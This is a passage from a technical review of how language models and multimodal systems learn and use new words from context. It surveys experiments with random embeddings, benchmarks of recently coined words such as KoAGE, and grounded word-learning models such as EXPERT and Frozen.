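Minnow gives the model a placeholder with extensively trained vectors. If a model could instead learn from context about a token with any vector, each new word could have its own token. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied when models can do this. They replaced a word's embedding with random numbers and tested whether the model could still solve a task when the context contained all the information it needed.

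One of their tasks was to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where X was the untrained token and Y and Z were ordinary letters. The model had to prefer Z to Y. The 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia learned to do this early in its training but later fell below chance, even as it became nearly perfect when X was an ordinary letter. GPT-2 large scored 2%, where guessing would score 50%. Simple copying may explain such a low score, because Y followed "X are" the first time.

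The researchers saw the same rise and fall in BERT models. All embeddings are random at the start of training, so the layers have to rely on context. Later, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives form separate groups, and the layers learn to get the part of speech from the vector. A random vector is then unlike those the layers have adapted to. In a small artificial version of the task, the ability disappeared just as the embeddings began to indicate the part of speech.

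Anand and colleagues therefore replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 training steps, a technique called active forgetting. In the artificial task, this kept accuracy on unseen tokens nearly perfect, but the model could no longer store anything in its embeddings. When they stopped replacing the embeddings after a certain point, the model could memorise frequent words and still handle new ones.

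They used a milder version on GPT-2 large, which was already trained. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random vectors, and restored the original embeddings after each step. Accuracy with the untrained token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%.

The GPT-2 test measures whether the model can use a new word as input, since the answer is always a familiar letter. The artificial task also required the model to output new words. After reading "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the model had to produce "happy dog dog", which it could do even when both words were random vectors. This worked because the model had tied embeddings, meaning it used the same vectors for input and output. In an untied model, a random input embedding would provide no information about the output embedding. The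 task needs only copying and distinguishing nouns from adjectives, but it involves two new words at once, which Minnow's single placeholder does not allow.

In-context learning can also fade for tokens with well-trained vectors. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small models to label handwritten characters. Each character's label always appeared in the context and was the same in every sequence, so the models could either look it up or memorise it. They first learned to look it up, then lost this ability while their training loss was still falling. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent this, but Anand and colleagues found that it does not preserve in-context learning for tokens with random vectors.

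There are several explanations for this. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the strategy that takes over still uses the labels in the context, but combines them with associations stored in the weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the training always favours memorising, and that a half-learned version of the memorised solution happens to resemble the general one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, attribute this to the shared space in which a transformer represents both the examples and the item in question. A model with separate pathways for the two kept both in-context and in-weight learning, though only on artificial tasks.

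Minnow's placeholder means something different in every episode, so the model has no fixed meaning to memorise and these strategies don't compete.

### Practice with new words

A language model that loses in-context learning for random vectors during training does not necessarily get worse at nonce words, because a nonce word consists of familiar tokens. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words, such as "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" as the word for one big zud, and the model then has to produce the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example will answer "wug-or-um".

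Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right form, six preferred the copy, and three were in between. Size did not determine which form a model preferred, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 did not. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the ability appeared late in training, and recognising the right form again came well before producing it. The model began to choose the right form from four options more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens, but wrote it without options only after about 3.6 trillion.

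Yang and colleagues then tested what kind of text teaches this. They continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a billion tokens of text. Passages that define a term and later use it made no difference. But when 3% of the text consisted of artificial documents that defined endings and then required them, the model went from almost never writing the right form to almost always doing so. As in Minnow, the model needed training in using the definitions.

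The benefit was narrow, however. Exercises in applying a definition made the model up to 17.6 percentage points more accurate at sorting texts into categories with made-up names, but did not help it with the word endings. Minnow's training may have similar limits. It improved Llama-3's definitions of new words, which were not part of the training, but those tests also gave the model example sentences in the format used in training.

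## Words coined after a model was trained: KoAGE and other tests of prompted models

The simplest way to teach a language model a new word is to explain it in the prompt, with no special training. OpenAI tried this with GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers first gave one example, which defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and used the word in a sentence about travellers who saw several of them. They then gave GPT-3 definitions of five more invented words, and it wrote a sentence using each.

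Researchers gave GPT-3 the definitions of five invented words and had it write a sentence using each. It wrote about a "Burringo", defined as a car with very fast acceleration, that sits in the garage and that a father drives to work every day. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The researchers reported every attempt and judged all five sentences correct or at least plausible.

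This is weak evidence that GPT-3 can use a new word in its own output, because the request named the word and GPT-3 only had to copy it and find a place for it. Most of the sentences also depend on little more than the word's broad category. A father could drive any car to work, and the sentence for "Gigamuru", a Japanese musical instrument, would also suit a trumpet. Smaller models could still fail at this task. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reran the prompts on OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which repeated the definition of one word and the example sentence for another.

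### Pronoun puzzles with invented words

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) replaced judgement by eye with questions that have a right answer. It adapts pronoun puzzles such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaces the deciding word with an invented one, such as "plest", and adds a definition, in this case to be scared of something, or to want to avoid it. Its 496 puzzles come from two existing collections, Winograd and WinoGrande.

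To get an answer, they put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the text that follows:

$$\ln p(y, d \mid x, o_1) - \ln p(y, d \mid x, o_2)$$

Here *x* is the text before the pronoun, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two candidates, *y* is the rest of the sentence and *d* is the definition. If the result is positive, the model has chosen $o_1$. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, which was first shown five solved examples. Guessing would score 50%.

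| Deciding word | Help in the prompt | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Original | Definition before the sentence | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| Invented | Definition before the sentence | 72.2 | 62.7 |
| Invented | Definition after the sentence | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| Invented | Synonym after the sentence | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| Invented | None | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| Familiar word with a new meaning | Definition after the sentence | 75.6 | 60.4 |

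Eisenschlos and colleagues report the fourth row as their main result, 17 points below the result on the original puzzles. But with the definition at the end, a left-to-right model reads "plested" before it learns what the word means. It can still succeed because a definition about fear is more likely to follow a sentence with the councilmen than one with the demonstrators. The third row, with the definition first, is a closer test of learning a word and then using it.

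Putting a definition at the front also lowered the model's accuracy by 10 to 12 points, even when the sentence contained the original word. The difference between the second and third rows, 11 to 13 points, is therefore the fairest estimate of how much the invented word itself lowered accuracy. Ten volunteers, who answered 15 puzzles each, got 91.7% and 83.3% right on the two collections with invented words. PaLM clearly learned something from the definitions, but less than people did.

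The puzzles test only how a model handles a new word in its input, because the answer is always a familiar phrase. A model could also solve them by working back from the definition to a word it already knows, such as "fear". The researchers checked this with 20 new puzzles about meanings that English has no single word for, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time ("estrenar" in Spanish). PaLM scored 76%, about the same as before, but the standard error is nearly 10 points with only 20 puzzles.

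### Learning from "because" and "although"

A sentence can reveal something about a word without defining it. "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. So does "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", since the speaker prefers wugs despite hating leafy vegetables. For *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) wrote 740 such sentences using 41 connecting words and phrases, such as "because" and "although", and put each sentence into 12 differently worded prompts. They tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

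Most of the models scored above chance on words like "because", but all 17 were at chance on words like "although". Larger models did not generally score higher. The best model, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on another model's examples to reason in writing, scored 82% on phrases like "for example" and more than 75% on "because".

When the researchers replaced the nonce words with the names of real things, as in a preference for mangos over kale, accuracy rose, particularly in larger models. A model that already knows that mangos are fruits can answer without interpreting the connective, which the nonce words prevented. Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge that "although" allows other readings in some contexts, which may account for some of the errors.

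Most of the questions required a yes or no, so they tested input use. Others asked which of two invented events came first, for instance "Blicketbash" or "Gextravaganza", so the model had to choose between new names, a task similar to the forced choice that output use requires. However, the position of the names can reveal the answer. For connectives such as "before" and "afterwards", always choosing the event mentioned first would be right 92.5% of the time.

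### Is the word really new?

All these tests assume that the word is new to the model, which can easily be false if a benchmark uses real words. In the COGS benchmark, for example, a model learns to translate English sentences into logical notation. Some words appear only once in the training sentences, such as "hedgehog" as a subject, and then in a different role in the test sentences, such as "hedgehog" as an object. But a model pretrained on web text has almost certainly already been trained on sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, such as ones about people feeding hedgehogs.

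In 2022 researchers replaced these words with strings such as "bahufowu" that did not appear in the pretraining text of T5, a Google model. After fine-tuning on the benchmark, T5 translated 64–69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 83% when the words were real. Earlier scores had therefore overestimated how well T5 could generalise from one exposure. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed that such replacements sharply lower the scores of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

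T5's main difficulty was the unfamiliar word itself, rather than its new role. It did about as badly when "bahufowu" kept the role it had in training, with 70–78% correct compared with 97% for the real words. Testing with familiar words had mostly hidden this problem. Accuracy was even lower for new tokens, at 32% when their vectors started at random values and 6% when they started at the average of the vocabulary's vectors. A smaller T5 scored 28% with new tokens after full pretraining and 75% without pretraining, which fits the finding of Anand and colleagues that pretraining can make a model worse at handling arbitrary vectors.

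An invented spelling avoids contamination, but it can suggest a meaning. Llama-3, for example, took a "wug" to be a small, furry animal. Real new words have the same problem because people usually build them from existing parts. In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having GPT-4 guess the meanings of new dictionary entries from their spelling alone, then favouring entries whose definitions were far from the guess. One was "tall relative", which means an influential patron.

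Another approach is to date real words and compare the dates with each model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. Such words come with real sentences and meanings that no experimenter chose. The dates are never exact, though, because a word may circulate before anyone records it.

### KoAGE: 4,271 dated Korean words

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 new Korean words and tested 21 models on them. They reported results separately for words from before and after each model's cutoff. They collected the words from published lists, web searches and 12.8 million documents, including newspapers and chat messages. A language model checked whether each candidate from the web and the documents was new when it first appeared. A native speaker agreed with it on 95.5% of a sample of 200 accepted words.

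The words include a phrase from 2026 that translates as "heat-wave pauper", and "gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence and is formed from one syllable of each of three words. The collection leaves out old words with new senses because it is too hard to establish when those senses first appeared.

Three tests measure what the models know or can work out:

1. The model defines the word, either from the word alone or with one real sentence that uses it. Another language model marks the definition as exact, partly right or wrong, and only exact definitions count.
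2. The model fills a gap in a real sentence from four options. The wrong options are a new word formed in the same way, a candidate that the collection process rejected, and a near-synonym that doesn't fit the sentence.
3. The model identifies how the word was formed, for instance by joining two words or by abbreviation.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first two tests. Guessing would score 25% on the gaps.

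| Models and words | Definition from the word alone | Definition with one sentence | Gap with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models, words before the cutoff | 34.7 | 51.7 | 91.1 |
| 13 proprietary models, words after the cutoff | 11.1 | 31.2 | 83.3 |
| 8 open models, words before the cutoff | 11.1 | 31.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 open models, words after the cutoff | 1.1 | 15.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, words after the cutoff | 19.5 | 41.5 | 100 |
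| Claude Sonnet 5, words after the cutoff | 11.2 | 41.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, words after the cutoff | 25.8 | 51.8 | 94.6 |

Each model was tested on a different set of words, those coined after its own cutoff, so the last three rows cannot be used to rank the models. Gemini 3 Flash has the best definitions, but its cutoff is January 2025, about a year earlier than the other two models' cutoffs, so its words are older.

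Few words are new enough to test the latest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff is February 2026, defined 16 of 82 words shown alone and 22 of 53 shown with a sentence, and filled all 22 gaps. With so few gaps, its true success rate on this task could be as low as 85%. Stronger models have come out since, so none of these figures describes the best current models.

When models could define a word coined after their training ended, the word's parts usually revealed its meaning. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of these words with the most transparent forms, but only 1.9% of those with the least transparent forms. The difference would probably be smaller if the models had often seen the words in training despite the cutoff.

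A word can be new to a model even if it was coined before the cutoff and occurred a few times in the training data. In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year. New words are rare at first. In Kim and colleagues' documents, words up to a year old at the cutoff typically appeared in six texts, and words at least five years old in 14.

In the third test, adding the correct definition improved the proprietary models' analysis of post-cutoff words by 10.8 points, but their analysis of older words by only 3.3 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that models keep their existing analysis of a familiar word. But some of the remaining errors involve distinctions that human annotators also disagree on, such as whether a word is a blend or an abbreviation.

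### Why choosing is easier than defining

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the difference between 31.2% and 83.3%. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1 - k}{4}$$

A score of 83.3% then corresponds to a *k* of about 78%. If the model can always rule out one option, *k* is still 75%. Indeed, the models rarely chose the rejected candidates, which account for 9% of the proprietary models' errors.

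The strict marking of definitions matters far more. Kim and colleagues compared the two tests on 1,225 words that occur in both, most of them from before the cutoffs. With one sentence to go on, the proprietary models gave an exact definition 50.3% of the time and at least a partly right one 80.6% of the time. They filled 90.4% of the gaps correctly. Partly right definitions therefore account for about three quarters of the 40-point difference between exact definitions and correctly filled gaps, and partial knowledge is often enough to choose between four words. The marking is also uncertain, because the judging model and a human expert agreed on only 72% of the definitions written with a sentence.

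The instructions add to the difference. In the definition test, the researchers told the models to write "don't know" instead of guessing a word's meaning, and marked that answer wrong. A cautious model therefore loses points on this test but not on the gap test, where the models had to pick an option.

A model can choose the correct word without having learned it. If a sentence describes someone who cannot afford to run the air conditioning in August, and one of the options is "heat-wave pauper", the model can choose it from the spelling alone. The proprietary models filled 85.9% of the gaps correctly for words they could not define, compared with 96.0% for words they could.

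The gap test shows little about whether a model can produce a new word itself, because it offers the word as an option and the model never has to retrieve it. It also includes no earlier sentence or definition from which the model could have learned the word. In CoLLEGe's gap test, by contrast, the model received example sentences for each new token, and the tokens' spelling gave no clues to their meaning.

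The definition test with a sentence measures learning from one exposure, but it tests only whether the model understands the word. For the 53 post-cutoff words that had a sentence, providing it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of exact definitions from 23% to 42%. Web search raised the share to 70%. Search is probably more practical for a user who meets such a word, but it can return a ready-made definition, so the higher score doesn't mean the model is better at inferring meanings.

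### Other benchmarks of recent words

In *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020–2023, such as "doomscrolling". They also found that models did worse at defining words than at multiple choice. A group of older models averaged 12.3% on definitions and 32.2% on filling in a blank from six options. One model defined an "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but it is a code for telling a bartender that a customer is in danger.

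A model could know a new word and still translate sentences containing it poorly. GPT-4 passed all three checks of its knowledge for 64 of 100 new words, but it produced good Chinese translations of only 53% of the sentences containing those words. For words on which it failed at least two checks, it produced good translations of 31% of the sentences.

One of Zheng and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring whether a model can produce a new word. They filled each gap in turn with the new word, a familiar alternative and 5,000 common words, then ranked the resulting passages by perplexity. The new word ranks highly only if its passage has lower perplexity than those with thousands of other words, and the model sees no list of options. But the score covers the whole passage, so it also depends on how well the model interprets the word. The researchers gave no definition or example first,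 so the test measures the model's existing knowledge.

Kim and colleagues describe SLANG as a test in which models infer the meanings of 408 recent entries from Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang. Deng and colleagues selected 300 dictionary terms a year for NewTerm. In one of its three tasks, models fill a gap by choosing between a new term and similar ones. The correct answer is sometimes a familiar term, so a model cannot succeed just by choosing the strangest option. Not understanding a new term reduced accuracy by more than 20%.

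*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese expressions but did not separate the results by training cutoff. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% of the expressions correctly. For some expressions, models also had to recover the ordinary phrase behind the new form. For example, the digits "886" sound like the Chinese for "bye-bye". Models sometimes explained an expression correctly but gave a paraphrase instead of the exact phrase.

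This resembles a gap between understanding a new word and producing it, but the model has to produce the old phrase, not the new word. The gap is clearest for expressions that split a written character into its parts, though there are only 23 of these. Kimi-K2.5 defined 82.6% of them and restored the old phrase for 59.1%. For phrases disguised by similar-sounding characters, where the model also saw an example of use, it defined 70.8% and restored 68.2%.

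### Coining a word

Models also coin new words. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that GPT-2 sometimes invented words that suited their context, such as "co-workplace" for a place where people work together. Coining a word differs from producing a learned one because the model doesn't have to match a form that someone else has already chosen.

Kim and colleagues ran two tests of coining, using only words that the model could not define. In the first test, they gave the model the parts of a real new word and had it build one. The proprietary models produced the exact word that people use in 37.4% of cases on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 63.1%. Adding a description of the meaning raised the average only to 37.9%, so the models relied mainly on the parts. They usually combined the parts the way people had, for example by blending. But when given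 only the description, the proprietary models used the same method as people only about 43% of the time.

In the second test, four copies of a model played members of a Korean online community over 12 episodes of group chat. They discussed something that people had coined a word for, but the researchers described it in the prompt without using the word and told the models that it had no fixed name yet. The researchers did not tell the models to invent a name, but they did mention that Korean speakers often form new words for long expressions.

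Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol settled on a shared name in all 19 sessions, and in nine of them the name was the same as the human word or close to it. Without the setup's personas, details of the community's culture and reminder about forming words, three models agreed on a name in only 8–24% of sessions. The full setup also influenced the kind of name chosen, since 32% of the shared names were abbreviations, twice the share among the human words.

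The questions at the end of each session come closest to testing whether a model can produce a new word. The researchers described the concept to each copy separately, without naming it, and asked whether a name for it had arisen and what it was. In 18 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 sessions, all four copies gave the same name. In most sessions where proprietary models agreed on a name, it had also come up again in at least three later episodes of the chat.

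Because copies of one model might think of the same name independently, Kim and colleagues also ran 32 sessions with four different models. In 31 of them, at least two models reported the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of these names, so models evidently pick up words from one another and produce them later from a description. But each session had only one concept to name, and the models could copy its name from the conversation. They never had to choose between two recently learned words, or to recall one without access to the conversation.

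## Learning names from scenes: models trained on episodes

A picture can show a new word's referent, the thing it names, instead of describing it as a definition does. But most pictures show several things, each with a shape, a colour and a position, so the learner has to work out which of these the word names. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine made this problem famous in 1960 with the example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal", "fur" or "running".

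Comparing scenes can help a learner work out what a new word means, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *MEWL*, give the example of a child who hears "daxy tufa" for a green cylinder and "hally tufa" for a magenta one. The shape and the word "tufa" stayed the same while the colour changed, so "tufa" probably means cylinder and "daxy" probably means green. Neural networks can do something similar if they learn to match pictures with the words that accompany them. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) reports that one such network, trained on a single child's experience, could match words even to pictures from an unrelated collection.

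Ordinary training on captions gives a model only indirect practice at matching words to parts of a picture. The loss measures how well the model predicts the caption, and Pal and Banerjee (2026) point out in *GAVAGAI* that nothing in it represents which part a word refers to. Forcing every word to match some part of the picture lowers accuracy, because most of the content words that parents say to children do not name anything visible. In a simulation with a realistic share of such words, this method matched no words correctly, compared with 5.8% for training on captions alone. Allowing a word to match nothing, together with a second constraint, raised accuracy only to 7.5%, although the same method reached 70% on clean data.

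### Filling a gap by pointing

In *Learning to Learn Words from Visual Scenes*, Surís, Epstein and colleagues (2019) trained a model called EXPERT to describe new pictures using words it had just encountered. Their main data were short narrations of kitchen videos, such as "stir paneer". They left some words out of training entirely, including "avocado", "ladle" and "mash".

EXPERT learns from episodes, each made of a few pictures with their narrations:

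1. The target is a picture whose narration has one or two words hidden.
2. For each hidden word, a reference example shows another scene whose narration contains that word.
3. Up to two distractors show scenes whose narrations do not contain it.

Suppose the target shows someone cutting an avocado, with the text "cut ___". One reference example has the text "wash avocado" and a distractor has "stir pasta". EXPERT has to fill the gap by pointing to "avocado". The probability that it points from gap *i* to word *j* is

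$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp\big(f(h_i) \cdot f(h_j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(f(h_i) \cdot f(h_k)\big)}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the internal states at the gap and at the word, and *f* is a linear map that the model learns. If the dot product is 2 for "avocado" and 0 for "wash", "stir" and "pasta", the probability of "avocado" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3), or 0.71. As with other pointer mechanisms, the word needs no trained output embedding.

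The researchers also varied how attention could carry information between the examples. In one version, each example could use only its own picture and words. In the default version, information could pass between examples only through the pictures, for example from the words "wash avocado" to the picture beside them, then to the target picture, and then to the gap. A third version had no restrictions. The table gives the percentage of gaps for new words that each model filled correctly. Flickr30k is a collection of photographs with longer captions.

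| Model | Kitchen, one distractor per reference | Kitchen, two distractors per reference | Flickr30k, one distractor per reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 13.5 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| BERT, text only, trained on the same data | 36.5 | 26.3 | 31.6 |
| BERT, text only, pretrained on 3 billion words | 53.4 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| BERT with pictures, no episodes | 63.4 | 57.5 | 32.1 |
| EXPERT, examples kept separate | 69.0 | 57.8 | – |
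| EXPERT, linked through pictures | 72.7 | 64.5 | 69.3 |
| EXPERT, no restrictions | 76.6 | 68.4 | – |

This is output use, since EXPERT has to choose the new word from its input, with no cue to the spelling. But the scores partly reflect grammar, because after "cut" a model can rule out every verb without using the picture. On Flickr30k, the pretrained text-only BERT did as well as EXPERT, though most of these words had probably appeared in the 3 billion words of text it was trained on.

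A harder test put five new words in the reference examples, only one of which was right. EXPERT chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 37% for a text-only BERT and 20% for guessing. Surís and colleagues also found that EXPERT's accuracy fell almost to chance without the pictures. This is weaker evidence that the pictures matter than the comparison with BERT, because in the default version of EXPERT, removing the pictures also removes the only way for information to pass from one example to another.

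Some errors came from using still images. For an image of a hand on a plate, EXPERT pointed to "place" and "put" when the answer was "grab". These actions are hard to tell apart in a single frame.

The researchers also tested new combinations of familiar words, such as "stir pasta", where both words appeared in training but never together. With both words hidden, EXPERT had each among its top five guesses 53.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for combinations from the training data. BERT with pictures dropped further, from 56.1% to 37.6%. The version of EXPERT that kept the examples separate did almost as well on new combinations (51.6%), so the benefit seems to come more from training on episodes than from exchanging information between examples.

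### An agent that picks up the dax

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) tested the opposite direction, from word to object. They put a simulated agent in a three-dimensional room with three everyday objects. The agent first explores, and whenever it looks directly at an object, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The software then moves everything and gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". It reassigns the names at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise that a dax is a cup.

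The agent's memory has two parts, which the researchers based on a theory that people store words and images separately. At each moment *t*, it stores a vector for the language it is receiving, $l_t$, as a key, and a vector for what it sees, $v_t$, as the value that belongs to the key. To use the memory, the agent computes a query *q*, finds the *k* keys most similar to it, and combines their values. Leaving out one processing layer, the result is

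$$r = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} s_j\, v_j$$

where the weights $s_j$ are larger for more similar keys and add up to 1. The instruction "Pick up a dax" can therefore retrieve what the agent saw when it heard "This is a dax".

After a billion steps of training, the agent picked up the right object 98% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. To achieve this, it also had to be trained to reconstruct the current image and words from its internal state. Without that additional task, it stayed at chance. The two-part memory was not essential, since a transformer trained with the same additional task also reached 98% when it could look back over 1,024 steps. But when the researchers cut both memories to 100 steps, about the length of an episode, the transformer fell to 73% while the agent with the two-part memory stayed at 98%.

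The agent could also combine a new word with words it had learned slowly. It followed instructions such as "put the dax in the box" almost perfectly after practising both lifting and putting with new names. When it had practised only lifting with new names, it still did much better than chance.

Its ability depended heavily on what it had practised:

- After training with three objects, accuracy was about 70% with five objects and 50% with eight. Training with more objects reduced this problem.
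- New objects caused almost no difficulty after training on 20 different objects, but accuracy dropped substantially after training on only three.
- When the agent had to pick up a different member of the same category, such as another chair, accuracy was about 55%. Practice with this kind of generalisation raised it to 88%.
- In a second simulated environment, only two or three of five training runs succeeded with the better memories. Accuracy on new objects averaged 55% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

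In all of this, the agent uses words only as input. It responds with movements and never has to name anything. It does reconstruct the words it is currently hearing, but that is only repetition. Its memory also works in one direction, from language to vision. Hill and colleagues note that making images the keys and language the values would suit tasks that require speech, but they did not test this. The experiment avoids the gavagai problem because the agent hears each name while looking at the object it belongs to.

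### Frozen: answering "dax"

The agent needed a billion steps of practice at one game. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) tried to get the same ability from a language model without training it on the game. Their system, Frozen, uses a 7-billion-parameter language model trained only on text and keeps that model's parameters fixed. A separate network converts each picture into two vectors the same size as the model's input embeddings, so the model can process the picture as if it were two tokens.

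The researchers trained only the picture network, on about three million pictures with captions. They used gradient descent to reduce the language model's error in predicting each caption, passing the error back through the language model's frozen layers. Each training example had one picture, but after training, a prompt could contain several pictures with text between them.

In the naming test, the prompt shows one kind of object with the text "This is a dax" and another with "This is a blicket". It then shows a new picture of one of the two kinds, followed by "This is a". The model has to write the right name and stop. Each nonsense name consists of two familiar tokens, whose output embeddings are already trained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes a classifier designed for few-shot learning for comparison.

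| Names | Pictures per name | Guessing | Frozen, pictures hidden | Frozen | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 | 46.7 | 57.9 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 45.3 | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 19.9 | 22.3 | 57.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.8 | 21.3 | 62.6 |

With two names, Frozen learned only a little from the pictures. It scored 58.9%. After the same correction for lucky guesses as in the KoAGE gap test, this means that it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing. With five names, it did not score significantly better than chance.

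These prompts began with a short explanation of the task. Without it, accuracy with two names and one picture each was only 29.0%, so the model must often have written something other than either name. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also report that different pictures of a category helped more than repeating one picture, but with two names, accuracy was only slightly higher with five different pictures (58.9%) than with one picture repeated five times (58.5%).

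The nonsense names account for only part of the difficulty. With the categories' real names, accuracy after three pictures rose to 66% for two names and 34.7% for five. Real names had an advantage because the picture network had learned from captions that contained many of them.

The naming test measures output use among names already in the prompt. The model can copy either name but has to match the new picture to the right one. A second test, Fast-VQA, mainly measures input use. After learning "dax" and "blicket" from pictures, the model answered a question about a new scene that showed both things, and the question used at least one of the two words. It gave the exact answer 7.9% of the time after five pictures per name, compared with 1.6% with no pictures of the named things. With the real names it reached only 10.5%, so most of the difficulty came from the questions themselves.

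Later models removed Frozen's main limit. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) included the two-name task in a set of tests for newer models. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores of 78.0% for GPT-4V and 98.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 72 billion parameters. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4.1 reached 100% with two pictures per name. They describe the task as a choice among five names, which suggests that the limit on the number of names is gone too. However, their software selected the example pictures most similar to the new one, which probably made the choice easier.

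### Finding a thing without its name

A model can produce the correct name without having found the right referent. If a picture shows a small yellow boat and a large white one, a model can write "boat" for the yellow one while relying on the white one. In *World-to-Words*, Ma, Pan and Chai (2023) therefore had a model fill a gap in a caption and draw a box around the thing the missing word refers to. They scored the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. For example, two 10-by-10 squares, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 of the 120 square units they cover, which gives a score of 0.67. The location counted as correct if the score was above 0.5.

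Their model, OctoBERT, learned from 30,000 pictures whose captions were linked to boxes around the things they mentioned. The researchers left out every picture whose caption contained one of 31 words, such as "elephant" and "pizza". The language model inside OctoBERT had already learned these words from text, so they were new only as names for things in pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

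| Test | Words from training | Left-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Word ranked first | 66.9 | 4.2 |
| Both | 47.0 | 2.3 |

Given a picture with the caption "Three men seated on a ___ in a small village", OctoBERT drew a box around the elephant but wrote "animal". Because the word was hidden, the model had to infer what belonged in the gap from the picture and the rest of the caption. The result is therefore not evidence that it could understand the word without being able to produce it.

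OctoBERT gave the left-out words an average probability of about 1 in 60,000. The original language model, RoBERTa, ranked them first 23.1% of the time without seeing any pictures. Marcus's argument probably explains much of the drop, because the left-out words were never the right answer during OctoBERT's training.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned OctoBERT on 8 to 32 captioned pictures per word, this time without boxes. They measured the result with a score that combines the word's probability with the overlap of the boxes:

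$$-\ln p(w) - \ln(\text{overlap})$$

A lower score is better. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.5 and the overlap is 0.8, the score is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. When the model learned all 31 words together, the average score fell from 11.58 to 3.09 after eight pictures of each, and to 2.01 after 32. A version that had not learned to link words to boxes reached only 2.54 after 32 pictures of each, so practice at finding referents helped the model learn names later.

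Performance on the familiar words dropped considerably. Their average score (higher is worse) rose from 1.79 to 3.15 after the first eight pictures, which is like dividing each word's probability by about 4. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe performance on these words as mostly maintained.

Learning one word at a time gave better scores for most of the new words. The score for "elephant" fell from 15.24 to 1.44 after eight pictures (lower is better), but the score for "crosswalk" fell only from 10.82 to 8.48. As in the 2017 experiment, these tests used only captions in which the new word was correct, so they would not show whether a model used the word too often.

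### People and models with an ambiguous referent

MEWL tests the gavagai problem directly. Each problem shows six computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with each scene described in invented words, then a seventh scene with five possible descriptions. The learner has to choose the right description, so MEWL tests naming only with the options supplied. Its nine tasks cover words for shapes, colours, materials, whole objects, positions and numbers, among other things.

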